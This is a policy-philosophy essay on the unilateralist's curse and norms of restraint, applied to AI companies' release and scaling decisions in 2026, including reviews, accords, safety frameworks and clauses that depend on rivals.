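The complaint about autonomy applies only in part. Fileva distinguishes autonomy in forming beliefs from autonomy in acting, and gives the example of a private who obeys an order he considers wrong. The private keeps the first kind and compromises the second. An actor who follows a norm of restraint does the same, but the norm is less demanding than the order because it doesn't require anyone to carry out a step they think harmful, only to refrain from a step they think good or from blocking one they think bad.

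Covaci mainly worries that people who repeatedly defer stop exercising their capacity to deliberate. How far this applies depends on the rule. Actors who vote must still think about the step, but if one actor always decides, the others have little reason to.

Keeping one's own belief also has a practical advantage, because a vote is informative only if the voters judge separately, without first moving toward each other's views. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* recommends the same split between belief and action: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

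### One actor decides

Bostrom and colleagues begin with a deliberately silly rule. The tallest person able to take the step should take it if and only if they believe its value is above zero, and nobody else should take it.

The rule works because height is unrelated to optimism, so the tallest actor is no more likely to overestimate a step's value than to underestimate it. For a step worth −1, the chance that it goes ahead falls from 58% with five actors deciding independently to 16%, the error rate of a single actor. The table compares this with a majority vote of the five.

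| True value of the step | Each acts on its own estimate | One appointed decider | Majority vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84% | 31% | 17% |
| −1 | 58% | 16% | 3% |
| +0.5 | over 99% | 69% | 83% |
| +1 | over 99% | 84% | 97% |

Both rules prevent some good steps, but they gain more by preventing bad ones. If true values are distributed as in the earlier calculations, five actors gain an average of 0.21 per step when each follows their own estimate, 0.28 when an appointed decider chooses, and 0.35 when they decide by majority vote. With perfect knowledge, they would gain 0.40.

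The tallest actor may be biased or mistaken, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people would accept such a rule. A group could instead appoint its most accurate member. If that actor's typical error were half the others', it would take the step worth −1 only 2% of the time, slightly less often than a majority of five ordinary actors would approve it. But the group would first have to agree on which member is most accurate. The rule as worded also covers only taking a step, so the actors would need a similar rule for who may block one.

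### Existing laws and customs

Under the first serious candidate rule, actors should defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if the curse would disappear once everyone deferred to them. Many laws already meet this condition because they require a democratic decision or give the decision to a particular official. Customs can meet it too. In the early 2000s, one research team published a way to make mousepox overcome genetic resistance, and another built poliovirus from chemicals. Some people thought these papers could help people make biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to seek outside advice before publishing them. The agreement had no legal force, but it meant that the most lenient editor no longer decided for everyone whether such information was published.

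This rule has the advantage of relying on institutions people already accept. But an institution may be biased, and national laws cannot solve an international problem. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, and that one goes ahead although the other nineteen decline. Deferring to national law here only shifts the unilateralist's curse to the level of nations, since the nation with the most favorable view of the step will allow it.

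Good national procedures reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Suppose each of the twenty nations lets a panel of five experts decide by majority. Each panel would then approve a step worth −1 only 3% of the time. If the panels err independently, the chance that at least one of the twenty approves it is still 47%.

If no suitable institution exists, the actors can create one. Bostrom and colleagues cite the American microbiologists who in 1974 suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety.

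### A majority vote

Under the next rule, each actor promotes a majority vote among those able to take the step, obeys the result, and encourages the others to obey it. The outcome then depends, in effect, on the median estimate, so one wildly optimistic actor cannot decide for the group. People also know and accept majority voting, which makes the rule more likely to be adopted.

The 3% in the table assumes independent errors. Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 version that majority voting tolerates some correlation between voters, and that the voters need only be right more than half the time on average. But if any two actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the majority approves the step worth −1 about 11% of the time, which is better than one decider's 16% but much worse than 3%. Another commenter on the LessWrong post describes the extreme case, in which most voters take their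 opinion from the same guru, so the vote counts one opinion many times.

A vote also reduces bias only when the voters' biases differ. Suppose five companies each overrate the step from the earlier example, worth −0.3, by half a typical error because each would profit from it. A single company favors the step 58% of the time, but a majority of the five approves it 65% of the time, because voting reinforces whatever view most voters hold, even a mistaken one.

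Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting has well-known problems and do not insist on it. They expect the best norm to combine several rules to suit the circumstances.

### An imagined vote

Actors can follow the last of the four rules without communicating. Each imagines a vote and takes the step if and only if it judges that a majority of those able to take it would approve. If every actor predicts the others' views correctly, the result is the same as a real vote, and the step worth −1 goes ahead 3% of the time.

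But if each actor assumes that the others share its view, any actor that favors the step will believe that most others favor it too. Each actor then goes ahead exactly when its own estimate is above zero, and the risk returns to 58%. Bostrom and colleagues expect the rule to help somewhat even when predictions are poor, provided that the most optimistic actors realize they are unusually optimistic.

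Even a perfectly rational actor may fail to meet that proviso. Suppose an actor knows only that good and bad steps are equally common and that its own estimate is +1. The step is then probably good, so other competent judges probably have positive estimates too. The actor should therefore predict a majority in favor, so the imagined vote does not restrain it. The silent correction used in epistemic deference avoids this problem because the actor supposes that the others have held back, whatever it would otherwise predict. An imagined vote restrains only an actor that knows something more, such as what its peers have said about similar steps, or that most steps of this kind turn out badly.

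Prediction errors also create a smaller version of the curse. Suppose each of five actors predicts the majority's view correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The step worth −1 then goes ahead about 43% of the time, because a single actor who overestimates support for it can take it alone. To bring the risk down to 12%, each would have to predict correctly 98% of the time.

### Who should vote

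Both voting rules count only the actors able to take the step. Bostrom and colleagues defend this mainly by arguing that these actors are often easy to identify. They also give reasons for making the group larger or smaller, and leave the question open.

One reason to include more people is moral. If two of three capable actors favor a step that will affect millions of people, and almost all of those people think it is harmful, a two-to-one vote seems a poor basis for going ahead. Another reason is accuracy, which the group could improve by admitting everyone competent to judge the step, whether or not they could take it. In the example of the five biased companies, adding ten equally well-informed voters with no stake in the outcome lowers the chance of approval from 65% to 34%.

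But outsiders may not be well informed, and in cases like the airborne HIV, nobody can safely inform them. If the experts instead imagine how the public would vote, they should imagine people who know the secret and ask whether they would want it released in the actual world, where few people know it.

A subtler problem is that a vote restricted to actors able to take the step excludes those who could have become able but chose not to. Suppose ten laboratories consider developing a dangerous technique worth −1, and every laboratory that judges it harmful abandons the work. Only those in favor can then use the technique, so any vote among them is unanimous. The technique goes ahead whenever at least one of the ten was too optimistic, which happens 82% of the time. The vote doesn't prevent this because the cautious laboratories lost their votes when they abandoned the work. This seems a decisive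 reason to count them wherever anyone can identify them.

There is also a case for excluding from a vote any actor who intends to ignore the result. Suppose five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project, and four agree to obey a vote. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues think that letting it vote may be unfair, because it would influence the others' decision without accepting the same sacrifice, and that excluding it might encourage nations to comply.

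In this example, excluding the fifth nation from the vote would not change how often the project goes ahead. If the fifth nation favors the project, it acts anyway. If it opposes the project, approval requires three of the other four votes whether or not the fifth takes part. Because the fifth nation did not need the vote it loses, exclusion is a weak incentive, and the case for it rests on fairness.

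### Why obey the rule

Rule consequentialism gives an actor who still believes the step is good a reason to obey. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, defines it as the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if people widely accepted and internalized it. Bostrom and colleagues think this code would plausibly contain a norm of restraint, because acting alone is risky and few people can correct their beliefs well enough to do without one.

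Hooker's general case for rules applies well to unilateralist situations. People who judge each act by its expected value often lack the information, spend too much effort on the calculation, and bias the result in their own favor. Others cannot trust someone who will break any rule whenever their calculation favors it. Hooker also considers how hard a rule is to teach, which favors a vote over the optimal threshold from the previous section, since few people could calculate it.

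Hooker's code also includes an overriding rule to prevent disasters. This exception could reintroduce the curse, because the actor most convinced that disaster is near would invoke it. A high threshold for using the exception limits this danger. If an actor may break the norm only when it estimates the step's value at more than +2, the chance that at least one of five actors takes a step that is really worth −1 is 0.7%, while a step worth +3 almost always goes ahead.

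The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a different justification, which Bostrom and colleagues cite as a parallel to their own. On his account, an authority's directives normally bind a person who would act better on the reasons they already have by following the directives than by weighing those reasons directly. A majority vote can meet this test. A company that wants to avoid harm takes the step worth −1 in 16% of cases if it relies on its own judgment and in 3% if it follows the vote.

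Raz adds that a binding directive replaces the reasons it depends on, rather than being weighed against them. This makes sense for a vote, because the result already includes the actor's own estimate, and an actor who obeyed only after weighing the result against that estimate would count the estimate twice. Because the directive replaces reasons for action, the actor is still free to think about them, as the slogan asks. Critics object that ignoring the facts of a case is irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Raz replies that people do best if they depart from a rule only in clear cases and do not reconsider it every time.

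Raz's test applies to each person separately, so someone with good enough judgment does not have to defer. If one company's typical error is half that of its four peers, it would take the harmful step 2.3% of the time alone, while a majority vote that includes it would approve the step 1.7% of the time, so it should still follow the vote. If its typical error is only 0.4 times theirs, it does better alone, erring 0.6% of the time compared with 1.5% for the majority. Few actors can show that their judgment is that much better than their peers', and Raz himself gives the danger of biased judgment as a reason to defer.

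An actor that holds another moral theory can adopt the same norms as practical guidelines rather than as basic moral principles. It then obeys them because that is the most reliable way to do what its own theory already requires.

### When others do not comply

Rule consequentialism judges rules by what happens when most people accept them, so it may seem to demand pointless sacrifices from someone whose peers don't accept them. Hooker traces this objection to David Lyons, who thought the demand unfair. Douglas Portmore later argued that people lack sufficient reason to follow a burdensome rule if doing so achieves nothing. Derek Parfit replied that the best rules must work well at different levels of acceptance, and would include one against sacrifices that "would do no good whatever".

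Rule consequentialists still disagree about which levels of acceptance a rule should be tested at. In *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, Hooker and Fletcher contrast Hooker's test at one fixed level, somewhat below full acceptance, with Michael Ridge's test across all levels. The choice matters a great deal in a small group, because one holdout among five actors means that a fifth of them reject the rule.

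In a unilateralist situation, however, restraint is rarely pointless. If one of five actors ignores the vote and follows its own estimate, the step worth −1 goes ahead 17% of the time, compared with 3% if all five follow the vote and 58% if none do. Even if the other four ignore the rule, the fifth lowers the risk from 58% to 50% by holding back, because in 8% of cases it would have been the only one to act. When a step is good, its restraint does almost no harm, since one of the other four will nearly always take the step.

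Parfit's exemption therefore rarely applies before anyone has acted. It does apply once someone has taken an irreversible step and a second actor would add no further harm, such as when a rival has already published the secret.

Raz's test gives much the same answer. An actor that cares about the common good still acts better by holding back, even when others don't, as long as its choice might be decisive. An argument from fairness would stop applying sooner. If actors owe restraint because they benefit from the restraint of others, they owe nothing when nobody else holds back. None of these arguments settles how large a private loss an actor must accept. Hooker limits the sacrifice required under his rules on helping others and preventing disasters, but deliberately leaves the limit vague.

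### Lone dissenters

The historical objection is more serious for this form than for the other two, because a norm of restraint stops dissenters even when they are right. Collective deliberation and epistemic deference leave dissenters free to act if they are still convinced at the end.

Almost every version of the norm would have barred Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. Secrecy rules forbade it. A decider appointed from among the officials with access would probably have refused permission. He could not have called a real vote without revealing his plan, and he would have expected to lose an imagined one. Only the wider electorate that Bostrom and colleagues propose might have backed him.

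This reply is reasonable, but it needs a limit. If people can choose whose views count after they know which answer they want, the rule restrains nobody. The principled version is to decide in advance to count everyone a step affects. Ellsberg's case departs from the model in another way. As a commenter on the LessWrong post notes, many of the officials who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Their refusal to release them was therefore weak evidence about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues similarly question whether Galileo's case fits the model, because it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did or whether everyone involved was seeking the common good.

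Bostrom and colleagues give two replies to the wider historical record that can lead to opposite advice. If past dissent turned out well by luck, people have no reason to rely on it again and should simply adopt the principle. If it turned out well because it offset too much deference to authority, the advice depends on whether that deference persists. They think it has weakened in science, where prizes now go to whoever is original and first. Where it remains strong, they concede that removing the curse alone could do harm, because nothing would then offset the deference.

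*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressure to conform is still strong nearly everywhere. People copy those around them, stay loyal to their group, and punish dissenters with anything from prison to lost promotions. Finding a better way of doing things is also hard in itself, and a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. In the few fields that need special caution, such as weapons technology, people already understand the dangers, and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. Those who want restraint should therefore point to specific harms.

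The earlier model shows how much this could matter. Suppose social pressure already makes each of five actors unwilling to support a step unless they estimate its value above 1.13, the best threshold for five actors. Acting separately, they take 95% of steps worth +1 and 8% of steps worth −1. If they also adopt a majority vote and stay just as reluctant, they almost never approve the harmful steps, but they approve only 40% of the beneficial ones.

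The historical examples are less persuasive. The post names Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be a false alarm, along with Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. Schindler and Tubman defied people who were not seeking the good of everyone, so the principle did not require them to conform. Petrov's achievement was not raising an alarm. Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, is a better example, but colleagues could have tested his advice and dropped it if it failed.

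The post is right that a group should find out how reluctant its members already are before it adds a rule. Its advice to argue from specific harms is also sound, but doesn't help when well-meaning actors have heard the arguments and still disagree.

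## What a norm of restraint asks of an AI company

A norm of restraint makes a difference only when a company would otherwise go ahead, and much of the restraint that AI companies showed in 2026 was ordinary caution. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet OpenAI's own safety requirements, according to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic paused the release of some new models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and postponed the full internal use of another model. These decisions probably made the public safer, but each company applied its own standard to its own model, and a more optimistic developer with the same evidence could have released the model.

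### The duties under each rule

Under the institutional rule, a company submits its model to the tests the law provides for, waits for the result, and does not release a model that fails, even if its engineers think the test is badly designed. It may criticize the test publicly and lobby for a better one. For a scaling decision, the company would notify the responsible agency before starting a large training run or using a new model in the company's own research, and would stop if the agency told it to. The rule also covers blocking, so a company that dislikes a lawful common standard may argue against it but must still comply.

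A vote requires more of the company, because the voters include its competitors. Before a launch, the company would describe the model to the other developers able to build something comparable, and would hold it back if the vote went against release. It might have a finished model and customers waiting, while the developers who voted against release gained from the delay. The company would then have good reason to suspect their votes, which is a further argument for including voters with no commercial stake.

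A yes-or-no vote is a poor way to make decisions about scaling, because the question is usually how fast or how far to go. Each company could instead name a figure, and all of them could adopt the median. Suppose five companies prefer waiting periods of 0, 14, 30, 60 and 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. The median is 30 days, and no company can move it closer to its own preference by exaggerating. If they used the average instead, which is about 39 days, the company that wanted 90 could raise the result by asking for 200.

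Companies also need a common unit if they want to vote on a limit to capabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. 凤凰网 gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will go below until monitoring and security reach defined milestones, which might include a better way to monitor models than reading their written chain of thought. Such a limit would bind the most optimistic company as well as the rest. But perplexity mainly tracks pre-training, and a company can make a model much more capable in later stages of training without lowering its perplexity.

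A company can estimate how an imagined vote on a release would go by looking at the safety rules its rivals publish for their own models. If its model would fail most of those rules, the company should expect to lose the vote and should hold the model back.

Some imagined votes on scaling are also easy to predict. Amodei calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its own successors without human intervention or understanding (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. So a company tempted to hand its research over to its models should predict that its peers would object. Predicting whether they want a new model to wait two weeks or three months before assisting human researchers would be much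 harder.

### Tests and laws a company could defer to

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a government review of certain frontier models before release. The review is voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Seventeen months earlier, Trump had revoked an order by President Biden that imposed mandatory duties on developers. The framework that followed in August provides for testing up to 30 days before public release.

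A company may decline this review, or release the model after a bad result. To follow the institutional rule, it would have to treat the review as mandatory and the result as binding. The review gives the company information, but it removes the unilateralist's curse only if every developer treats a bad result as a veto.

Suppose they all did, and the reviewers were as accurate as a single company, with independent errors. A step worth −1 would go ahead only if at least one of five companies favored it and the reviewers approved it. That would happen 9% of the time, compared with 58% if each company acted on its own estimate. A step worth +1 would go ahead 84% of the time.

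California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is binding but gives the state no power to forbid a release. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and notify the state of serious incidents. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. Because each developer writes its own framework, one that makes few commitments leaves the state little to enforce there.

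European law goes further. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them and to have a model restricted or withdrawn. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a recognized way to comply. Its signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Each signatory makes that judgment itself, so the most optimistic one can still go ahead when the others would not. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is an outside check, but it comes too late once a company has published the weights.

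OpenAI keeps legal requirements separate from its own rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the Californian and European requirements. Its older *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. This separation fits the institutional rule well, because a law that permits a release does not require it.

The laws cover scaling less thoroughly. California requires developers to report on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the European code applies during training, but only to models that a company plans to offer in Europe. An American company doesn't need anyone's permission to start a training run or to use a new model to help develop the next one.

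### Where national law stops

If AI companies defer to national law, the most permissive country still decides for the rest, as in the geoengineering example. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each ran one mandatory review, as accurate as a single company and independent of the others. There would be a 40% chance that at least one of them approved a step worth −1, compared with 16% for a single shared review.

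How much this matters depends on the type of release. Europe can refuse a hosted model that American officials have approved, which protects its own users to some extent. But if a company lawfully publishes weights in one country, people in every other country can get them. Harm from an accident during internal research could also cross borders, no matter which country had permitted the work.

A shared review looks distant. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The two governments have at least started to exchange information, and Amodei welcomes a White House agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could give each side facts that only the other has, but each could still approve what the other would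 forbid.

Amodei would also reduce the number of nations able to act. According to 凤凰网, he wants to combine American safety rules with strict export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies while they work on safety. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that the lead is long enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. The two disagree mainly about how soon researchers will learn to align very capable systems. National law could achieve much of what is needed if Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but if Lifland is right, an American law would not give researchers enough time to solve the problem.

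### Rivals who offered to slow down

In the second half of 2026, the leading companies repeatedly said in public that they were willing to slow down. The exchange began in June, when Anthropic called for an option to pause AI development and OpenAI answered that governments must decide. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, published on June 2, would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI's answer amounts to the institutional rule, but no American institution then had the power to make that decision.

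The July employee statement did not commit anyone to anything either. It did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the agreement among staff of different companies was "striking".

The statement contributed to a norm of restraint mainly by showing rival companies each other's views. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that he had signed the statement because it helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. A company imagining a vote could now predict more confidently that senior people at its rivals would support some limit on automated research, though it still couldn't tell which one.

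Amodei's September plan was the first in the series to bind a company. He divided its measures by who had to agree to them. Anthropic immediately committed itself to admitting embedded evaluators. Common standards and limits on the rate of progress would need agreement from the other companies in democratic countries and some help from governments. Worldwide limits would also need agreement from authoritarian governments.

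Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He soon added that the shift toward safety would have a downside but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). By September 15 he was saying that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*). Elon Musk of xAI and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed within hours of Amodei's essay (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax.

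The companies agreed fastest to admit evaluators, the part of the plan that demanded the least of them. Evaluators can help outsiders check a promise to wait, but admitting them doesn't slow development. The companies had no common rule on the rate of progress to sign. In October Altman presented three proposals that the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

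### The White House accord

On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outsider should check it again, and a committee of independent directors should oversee the whole arrangement. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

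Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms partly as "police yourselves". As a moral norm, the accord has some useful features. Every signatory has the same duties and knows that the others have accepted them, and they can complain about one another at the regular meetings.

None of the accord's four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop training or postpone a release. A company that is alone in thinking its model safe can monitor the model, have the monitoring audited, and release it. The closest thing to a prohibition is that companies should ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. This addresses the kind of accident through which one company can harm everyone, but each company still decides what precautions are enough.

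Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could act as an appointed decider if the government let it refuse a release, but the administration has shown little interest in such powers. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

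### The proposals of November

On November 30 Amodei proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier, and he had Anthropic immediately adopt weaker versions of some of the law's provisions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with two principles for the whole industry. The first would limit how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's, and the limit would rise as safety techniques improved. The second would require developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each capability threshold.

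Amodei's law would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later models. Anthropic's own version is the 14-day wait mentioned earlier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the difference as a sign of the pressure to balance safety against investors' demands.

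The 14-day wait is short, but it comes closer to a norm of restraint than anything else the companies did that year. It applies to every Anthropic model that advances the frontier, whether or not Anthropic thinks the model is safe. An Anthropic researcher convinced that the new model would do only good must still wait, though the company may use it for safety and security work immediately. But Anthropic adopted the rule on its own, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic remains free to drop the rule when it most wants to go ahead.

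The table sets out what each step in the sequence required.

| Step in 2026 | Who is bound | To what | On what condition | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call for an option to pause, June | Nobody | Nothing yet | Others must create the option | Neither |
| Executive order, June 2 | Companies that volunteer | Government review before release | The company agrees to it | Release, by a short delay at most |
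| Employee statement, July | Nobody | A request to the US government | None | Neither |
| Amodei's first step, September | Anthropic, then OpenAI by promise | Admitting embedded evaluators | None | Neither |
| Amodei's second and third steps, September | Nobody yet | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies and governments agree | Mainly scaling |
| White House accord, September 29 | Six signatories, morally | Monitoring, audits and board oversight | None, and no penalty | Neither |
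| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 30 | Anthropic | Keeping new frontier models out of capabilities research for 14 days | Anthropic may change it | Scaling |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 30 | Frontier companies | Tests, thresholds and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Congress passes it | Both |
| OpenAI's two principles, November 30 | Nobody yet | A ceiling on capabilities and proof of safeguards | The industry agrees on a measure | Both |

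Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much time the November steps would gain. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout AI's takeover of AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run gains only two or three days, because its researchers keep working in the meantime. A waiting period delays automation more because it applies to each new model.

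These are median results with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, though Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the postponement. Postponing also had purposes other than delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

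Critics who think the danger is close find the figures absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability, so six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving a little more slowly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

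### What reaching a threshold obliges

A safety framework is a company's published account of which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. It resembles a norm of restraint because the company writes the rule before it knows which model the rule will restrict.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High threshold, which mainly restrains release, and a Critical threshold, which also restrains scaling. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At Critical, it must have such safeguards during development as well, even if it never plans to release the model. In the April 2025 version, AI reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement once it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had worked out what safeguards would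 be adequate.

But OpenAI applies the rule to itself. An internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the leadership is too optimistic about a model, it is also likely to conclude too readily that the model hasn't reached a threshold and that the safeguards suffice.

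Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress shows that little may follow when a company reaches one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, so reaching the threshold does not by itself oblige it to stop training. Anthropic said in November that it had reached the threshold. The postponed training run and the 14-day wait came that same month, but Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral.

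Separate frameworks can also reproduce the unilateralist's curse. If five companies each set their own threshold for a dangerous capability, the company with the most permissive threshold will release first, and all five will have followed their own rules. The frameworks would form a norm of restraint if they shared a threshold and someone other than the developer judged whether a model had reached it. Amodei's proposed law and OpenAI's two principles are both steps toward this.

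### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a dangerous model without them. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

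Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some measures protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and that it may adopt them only if others do. Anthropic's policy also makes some commitments conditional on others doing the same, because Anthropic fears that a developer who pauses alone leaves AI development to the least careful companies.

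These reasons have merit. A safeguard that stops one company's model from explaining how to make a pathogen achieves little if a rival's equally capable model will explain it to anyone, and the norm of restraint does not require sacrifices that do no good. Conditional promises can also make cooperation more stable, because a company considering abandoning the restraint knows that its rivals will soon do the same and that it will gain little.

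However, the clause lets the least cautious company lower the standard for everyone, because once one optimistic company releases a model, all the others are allowed to follow. This is harmless only if later releases add nothing to the damage. That may be nearly true of published weights, at least when the models are equally capable, but it usually isn't true of hosted models, because each service with weaker safeguards reaches more users and gives attackers another system to try.

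Each company with such a clause must also judge for itself when the clause applies. Suppose five companies have one, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one relaxes its safeguards without good reason. Its release of a less protected model then gives the others a real reason to relax theirs.

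OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger. If it followed them strictly, the requirement that overall risk not rise would rule out most harmful adjustments. But OpenAI, which wants to compete, also decides whether that requirement is met. The clause would fit a norm of restraint much better if an independent evaluator had to confirm both the rival's failure and the claim that matching it would add no risk. OpenAI could also restore its stricter safeguards if the rival improved its own.

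### Whether companies keep their promises

A norm with no penalty depends on companies keeping their word. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on eight promises that companies had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

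A company may score low and still have kept its promise, if it protects its weights well and publishes nothing about how. But compliance that rivals cannot see does little to sustain a norm among them, since each company restrains itself partly because it sees the others doing so.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a good deal just by imitating each other. The ratings measure what companies promised in writing, and a company with a well-written framework may still ignore it.

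The most important promise for a norm of restraint is *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise covers both release and scaling, and makes no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic signed it, and less than two years later gave up its own unconditional pledge to pause, citing competitors.

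AI companies have kept promises to admit outside evaluators better than promises to stop. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access within weeks of promising to, and OpenAI followed with narrower access than Altman had pledged. A few cases cannot establish a pattern, but the difference fits the companies' incentives. A company can admit evaluators without falling behind its competitors, whereas a promise to stop applies when stopping would hurt the company most.

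### Who should set the pace

Many critics reject the idea that AI companies should decide how fast AI develops, but they disagree about who should. The Trump administration largely trusts the companies to police themselves and distrusts the rules they propose. Karpf and others think the industry should not be in charge of restraining itself. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that officials with the power to block models would make many contested judgments, but he still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

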